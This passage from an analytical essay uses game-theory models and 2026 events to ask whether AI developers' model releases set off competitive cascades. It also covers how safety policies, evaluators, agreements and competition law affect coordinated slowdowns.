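The real pace is faster. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models released by four companies between 1 January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. OpenAI's three rivals therefore released 30 models in 322 days. But companies often release several models on one day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the third row of the table assumes a third fewer launch dates than models. The last row uses only the six weeks from 7 October, when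 the four companies released 12 models, nine of them from OpenAI's rivals.

| Chance that a rival's release follows by coincidence | Within two days | Within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, each releasing every 60 days | 12.5% | 37% |
| After an OpenAI release, at the 2026 pace | 17% | 48% |
| The same, with a third fewer launch dates | 12% | 35% |
| After an OpenAI release, at the pace of October and November | 35% | 78% |

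Someone looking for pairs would notice a rival's release just before OpenAI's as well as one just after. At the 2026 pace, a rival's release falls within two days of an OpenAI release, in either order, between 22 and 31 percent of the time. The two-day gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore unremarkable.

Same-day launches are rarer. Every dated release in the first table fell between Monday and Thursday, and the period had 184 such days. If OpenAI's 14 models and Anthropic's 12 had each come out on a random one of those days, the two companies would have launched on the same day 0.9 times on average, or 0.4 times if each had a third fewer launch dates. They did so at least twice, on 5 February and 22 September. Chance would produce two or more same-day launches in 6 to 23 percent of such periods. That is mildly surprising, but less so when all four companies are counted, because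 chance would then produce about two to four same-day launches.

The November cluster, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models within ten days, could be a coincidence. The chance that all three release something in a given ten-day stretch is only about 1 to 3 percent, but the year to 18 November contains 32 such stretches, and the chance that it happens in at least one of them is between 30 and 64 percent. This calculation treats minor models and flagships alike. Three flagships in ten days would be less likely, though how much less depends on which models count as flagships.

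None of this rules out cascades, because one year of launch dates is too little data to detect them. With about 30 launches, a rival's release would follow within two days in about four cases by chance. If one launch in ten also set off another within two days, the total would rise to six or seven. But chance alone produces six or more in about 17 percent of years.

Changes in who is ahead are no better as evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that both companies cite. If 凤凰网's report of Carbon's rise is also right, first place changed hands twice within a few weeks. Losing first place gives a developer a reason to hurry, but the lead could change this often without any such reaction, because progress is fast enough that a new flagship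 often takes first place simply by being the newest. If three companies released flagships equally often and in random order, and each new one took first place, the leader would change at two out of three releases even if no company reacted to another.

### Other reasons for releases to bunch

Developers depend on the same few chip suppliers and receive each new generation of chips at about the same time, so their large training runs may finish in the same season. This could explain several launches in one autumn but not two on the same morning, because training runs and safety tests vary in length by far more than a day.

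Events other than rivals' releases could explain why launches fall closer together. OpenAI advertised its Codex app during the Super Bowl, the American football final, which took place three days after the February launches. A company that has paid for such an advertisement has good reason to release a better coding model that week, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists Fable 5.2 on 9 November and, for the next day, the start of a roadshow, the meetings where a company presents its shares to investors before selling them to the public. In *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026), Infostart connects the launch to the share sale, which it expected as early as the following week. Anthropic is more likely to have chosen that date because of investors than because of Google or OpenAI.

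Competition for attention is different, because it does involve rivals. A developer may launch on the same day as a competitor to share the headlines, or wait a few days to have them to itself. This motive can therefore delay a release as well as hasten it, usually by days. The effect on safety depends on how much testing a company gives up. A company that releases a finished model on Tuesday instead of Thursday may give up none, while one that rushes to be first could skip a month of tests. Release dates alone would not show the difference.

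### When developers held back

If early releases set off others, rivals should go ahead when one developer holds back. The first case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Anthropic kept this approach for later models. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strict safeguards (Ata 2026, *Anthropic just released its most powerful AI model yet*). From version 5.1 on, it has sold the same underlying model as Fable for everyone and as Mythos, with fewer restrictions, for vetted users.

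PYMNTS reports that OpenAI similarly gave only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have faced the same danger and reached the same conclusion. Either way, Anthropic's decision to restrict access did not lead its closest rival to offer a comparable model to everyone.

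Pauses in training drew a cooler response. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in and to evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking skills. It wrote that the extra security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5.1. It may have been taking advantage of its rival's delay, or it may have planned a September launch all along.

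GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of how holding back can put a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but withheld it over safety concerns, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that new safety requirements slow its releases. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release, depending on the intended day in October. By then Google had released the first models of its Gemini 4 series and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. Neither company waited for OpenAI, but no one outside them knows whether they sped up, since they may have planned those dates before OpenAI withheld its model.

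OpenAI lost time but, unlike a late player in a clock game, did not lose its place. It could still launch GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Anthropic's best model. The lost time still mattered, and OpenAI later said that a separate pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

Meta also delayed one of its Muse models. We can learn little about rivals from this case, because we can measure a delay only when the original date is public. Meta was also releasing other models in the meantime, and seven of the 44 models in Amar Ujala's count are Meta's.

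### Rules that refer to rivals

The strongest documentary evidence for a cascade mechanism is in AI developers' safety policies. Two of these policies contain rules under which one company's conduct can change another's safeguards.

#### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the capabilities that make a model dangerous, such as skill at hacking, and the safeguards that each requires. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

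Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and two rivals at 6 and 3. If the rival at 3 releases a dangerous model, OpenAI's rule lets it lower its safeguards to just above 3. If the rival at 6 had the same rule, it could do the same. The least careful developer would then set the minimum for all three. Another dangerous release, with safeguards at 1, would lower that minimum again.

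The first condition is meant to stop this, but it gets easier to meet as developers release more models carelessly. When a dangerous model is already available to anyone, a second one with weak safeguards adds less risk than the first did. It still adds some if it is more capable or reaches many more people.

The clause concerns safeguards, but it could also affect release dates. If a safeguard takes six weeks to build, a company that drops it can release up to six weeks sooner. This would be a release cascade in which the second developer also takes less care than it had planned.

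Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, but a less noticed passage may matter more. Under it, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk already posed by other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary review and OpenAI does not have to announce it, so rivals' releases could influence its decisions without outsiders noticing.

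The clause still appears to stand. In May 2026 OpenAI described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September it still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified Astra as the first model to reach Critical, the framework's highest level of danger. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but no new version seems to have come out by the end of November.

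OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause either. Its own rule would have required it to say so, and the changes it published in 2026 all added safeguards. It required stronger isolation of its research computers and more monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

#### Anthropic's conditions for a delay

Anthropic's earlier policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

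Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, gives the argument in more detail. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

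This worry is reasonable for a developer that stops permanently, but less so for one that stops for a few weeks. OpenAI lost some weeks with GPT-6.1 Astra and could still compete. Every developer can also make the same argument. If each refuses to pause because the others might not, all of them continue even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three commitments that depend on its rivals. The two that promise a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could do the work of all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic is not known to have placed any of the models released in 2026 in this group.

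If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But it will delay only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress can therefore directly end a delay, even if the rival only comes close and releases nothing.

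If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

Under these rules, neither commitment to delay applies if Anthropic is not clearly ahead and even one competitor is careless. An April revision made explicit that Anthropic might pause anyway, but the company has not promised to.

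The same gap exists when Anthropic doesn't know which situation it is in. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell and will have to use its judgement. Developers do not see each other's unreleased models and have only partial knowledge of each other's safeguards. In an essay of 30 November, reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could therefore fail to apply even if every competitor was being careful.

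## Would shared information make developers wait longer?

Developers often set their safeguards without knowing what their rivals are doing. Sharing more information could help, but the theory of clock games suggests being careful about which information they share. When traders wait longer to sell, the price stays wrong and buyers overpay, whereas a longer wait before an AI release gives the developer more time to test and repair the model. Anything that makes traders sell sooner might therefore lead developers to cut safety work short.

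In the theory, traders sell sooner when their messages arrive closer together, and they sell immediately when everyone gets the message at the same time. If traders can see each other's sales, the first one also starts a rush to sell.

Suppose again that five developers have each given a finished hacking model only to defenders, and that none knows how many of the others are ready. A new rule then requires every developer to announce the date its model was finished. All five soon know that all five are ready, much like traders who all know when the price passed the true value, and the theory predicts that they will release their models almost immediately.

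This is an inference from a model of asset prices, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI developers. The effect may also be small, because the six traders wait only about 2 periods when there is a single slot, and public messages could shorten their wait by no more than that. An announcement also cannot speed up the release of a model that is still in training.

Shared information would sometimes slow a release. For example, OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry ChatGPT out if it had known that Anthropic was keeping its own chatbot private, as one weak source reports.

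### When rivals know each other's strength

A different kind of model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), also suggests that information can be dangerous. In it, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster, so a level of 0.7 gives a 70 percent chance of success.

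A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the two strongest teams have capabilities of 2.6 and 2.2, everyone knows this, and enmity is 1. If the leader took every precaution, the second team could overtake it by taking fewer. So the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, where the second team could at best tie by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the second team is less willing to risk a disaster to win, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.8.

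The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to five teams. A larger μ means capability matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Risk of disaster if teams know no capabilities, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0% | 7% | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

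A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low, and a low-capability team wins only if all the others are even weaker. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which often happens even among strong teams. In the last row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because capability matters little and the teams care less about losing.

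Developers now test their AI models thoroughly, so the column in which nobody knows even their own strength is no longer realistic. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model choose how careful to be in a single race, while a developer in a clock game chooses when to move. In both models, though, knowing that a rival is close can make a developer less careful, and in the race model a clear lead has the opposite effect. In the first row, with public capabilities, the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution in 40 percent of races.

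### Keeping an agreement

So far each developer has decided alone. If developers agreed to wait, each would need to know that the others were keeping their word, which secrecy would make harder. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements.

Suppose five developers agree to go slowly for a year, which is worth 10 a month to each of them as long as they all comply. A developer that secretly goes at full speed gains an extra 30 a month until the others find out. Then they all speed up, and everyone loses the 10 a month for the rest of the year. If the others find out after one month, the cheater gains 30 and loses 110. If they take six months, the cheater gains 180 and loses 60. Cheating from the start pays only if it stays hidden for more than three months.

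The fixed end date weakens this agreement. With less than four months to go, a developer gains by cheating even if the others notice within a month, because they have too little time left to retaliate. Everyone can foresee this, so the agreement unravels from the end, as a bubble with a known last date does. Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing to go slowly until their models pass a certain test, as long as nobody could predict when that would happen.

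The effect of sharing information on the wait therefore depends partly on whether the developers have an agreement to protect. If they don't, news that a rival is ready gives a developer a reason to hurry when being late would hurt it badly. Shared information helps sustain an agreement if it exposes a breach quickly and the developers expect to compete long enough afterwards for retaliation to hurt. It does not help against a developer that never joined and is close to catching up.

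Developers could also share different information with different people. An outside evaluator could check that a company had run the tests it promised and not tell its rivals when the model would be ready. That would make it easier to keep an agreement without starting a rush to release.

### Why nobody wants to slow down first

An agreement to slow down needs enough developers to join at about the same time, which resembles the traders' synchronization problem. Traders eventually sell even though they cannot coordinate, because the first to sell gets a good price and they fear being late. The first developer to slow down would instead lose sales to the others, so developers don't compete to be first and the race can go on indefinitely.

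This is closer to Morris's 1995 model of workers, in which working alone is a waste and nobody ever starts if their clocks differ even slightly. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that his result requires the workers to go only by their own clocks. If they could all see the same clock, they could agree to start at nine, and the plan would hold because no worker has a reason to start before the others. Traders cannot use a public date in this way, because each would sell a little before it.

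A public date could therefore help developers slow down, as long as each one wants to slow down when the others do. Suppose there are five developers, and a slowdown works only if all of them join. Compared with a race, each gains 20 if all five slow down. A developer that slows down while any of the others race loses 30, and one that races while the other four slow down gains 10. Each developer then prefers to join if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other four will. If the four decide independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to join for a developer to be that sure. A date that everyone has publicly accepted could give developers that confidence.

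If the developer that races alone gains 40 instead of 10, it does better by racing whatever the others do, so no date would make it wait. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which game they are playing. Developers may also disagree about which game it is, since one that takes the risk of disaster more seriously expects to gain more from a joint slowdown.

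#### Going first when others can follow

If developers could see who has slowed down, slowing down first might be safer. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026) study a large group facing a task of unknown difficulty. Each member has a rough private estimate of the difficulty. The payoff from joining is the share of the group that takes part minus the difficulty. Members can join immediately, or wait to see how many others have joined and then join for a smaller payoff.

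Suppose the difficulty is 0.6 and 40 percent of the group join at once. If nobody followed, each of them would lose 0.2. But the rest can work out the difficulty from the turnout and see that everyone gains if the whole group joins. Once they join, the early members get 0.4 each. If waiting reduces the payoff by a fifth, the late ones get 0.32.

When estimates are accurate, people are much more willing to join at once if others can follow. They do so at almost any difficulty below 1, the limit at which the task is worth doing, whereas with only one chance to join they would do so only if they thought the difficulty was below about one half. Park and colleagues assume that members who waited always join when joining together is worthwhile. They find that the second chance makes the group better off when estimates are accurate enough or the loss from waiting is large enough. Otherwise it can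 make the group worse off, because too many people hold back.

A slowdown differs from this task because the last developer to slow down may gain by being late, since it keeps selling new models in the meantime. In Park and colleagues' model, the less people lose by waiting, the fewer join at the start. They do not study a case where people gain by waiting, but extending their condition to that case implies that nobody joins at the start.

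### What developers and governments did in 2026

The theory suggests two ways to help developers slow down together. One is to give them a common signal for when to start. The other is to change the payoffs so that a developer loses less by slowing down or gains less by racing. The table sorts the main steps of 2026 by these two approaches.

| Step | Date | Does it give a common signal to slow down? | Does it change the payoffs? |
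|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July | No, but it shows that many share the concern | No |
| Pledges to admit embedded evaluators | From 12 September | No, though evaluators could report a breach | Only if someone acts on their reports |
| White House accord | 29 September | No | No, because it is voluntary |
| Incident hotline between the United States and China | September | Possibly, between the two governments | No |
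| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | Announced 30 November | No | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | 30 November | Yes, if it set the same limits for everyone | Yes, if a regulator enforced it |

#### The letter

The signatories of the July letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reprints the text and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies. According to a tally he quotes, the signatories included nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

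Like the father's announcement to the muddy children, the letter turned something many people already believed privately into common knowledge. Employees at each company could now see that their counterparts elsewhere were worried too. But the letter gave no date for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing, but they gave no date either.

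#### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes that AI companies first give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step unilaterally. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

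Here Anthropic moved first and OpenAI, its main rival, followed almost at once. A developer loses few sales by admitting evaluators, so Anthropic risked little by going first and OpenAI would have gained little by refusing. A pledge to delay models would be a harder test of whether rivals follow.

Keeping the pledge has taken longer. In October OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with evaluators, according to a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by late November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

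Amodei expects that voluntary standards will "go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Rivals could also punish a breach by speeding up again, but only if they had agreed on a limit and heard that someone had broken it. No such limit exists yet, so an evaluator can only check a company against its own promises.

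The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects that METR, the non-profit that Amodei names as an example, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties do not show that an evaluator would hide a breach, but rivals would have less reason to keep their side of an agreement if they suspected that it might.

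Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also endorsed the essay. According to Outlook India, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, several developers would hold finished models, each unsure how many others were doing the same. The industry would look much more like a clock game, and this is when public announcements of readiness would be most likely to start a rush.

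#### The accord

In late September President Trump presented an accord encouraging AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A signing ceremony would have been a convenient moment to announce a shared limit, since every company would have learned of it on the same day. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump praised the companies for policing themselves. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

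The hotline, which Amodei mentions in his second essay, is closer to a common signal. One government could use it to tell the other about an incident, and each would then know that the other knew. But they would still have to decide how to respond.

#### A delay and a draft law

In a post about the second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The post appears in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that accuses him of seeking rules that favour his own company. Giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice and evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down without waiting for others. Because the delay applies to training, it may not show up in release dates for months, and rivals have little way to check it.

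The second essay also proposes principles for a law. As Hot Air summarizes them, companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block both its release and its internal use. Companies would share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. Regulators could then check on each company without revealing its plans to competitors.

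### Why developers cannot simply agree on a date

American competition law makes it legally risky for companies to agree on a limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements under the rule of reason, but they treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a bare agreement to restrict output, in which case even a strong safety argument would probably not make it legal. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

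Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down together with one to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule. A court would view the research agreement more favorably, but that agreement does nothing to solve the synchronization problem, because each company still decides its own timing.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to organize safety talks until the government takes the lead. The American Conservative argues that slowing development would protect established companies from new ones.

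These critics have a point, because a joint delay can be profitable even if nobody does any safety work. Suppose each company's model earns 100 a month until a better one replaces it. If the companies agree to replace their models every eight months instead of every six, each model earns 800 instead of 600, and customers wait longer for improvements. Outsiders could tell this apart from a safety measure only by checking what the companies did with the extra two months. Evaluators are better able to check this than to enforce a limit.

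A shared test could replace the shared date. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the research organisation GovAI, suggests that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. From a failed test, all developers would learn at once that it is time to pause, but also that a competitor has built something powerful. The news stops the race if the others have to pause as well, but it could speed them up if they are free to continue.

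A law would avoid the competition problem, because companies would be following the government's limit instead of one they had agreed among themselves. Amodei, in a passage from his first essay quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulation of all American developers the most effective method because it covers those who would not cooperate voluntarily. It would not cover developers abroad, including the Chinese makers of many of the best open-weight models. If the leaders went at half speed and these followers kept their pace, a lag of four to seven months would disappear in eight to fourteen months. Amodei hopes that slowing down would provide an extra year or two. The followers might take longer to catch up if they depend on copying the leaders' models, because there would be fewer new ones to copy.
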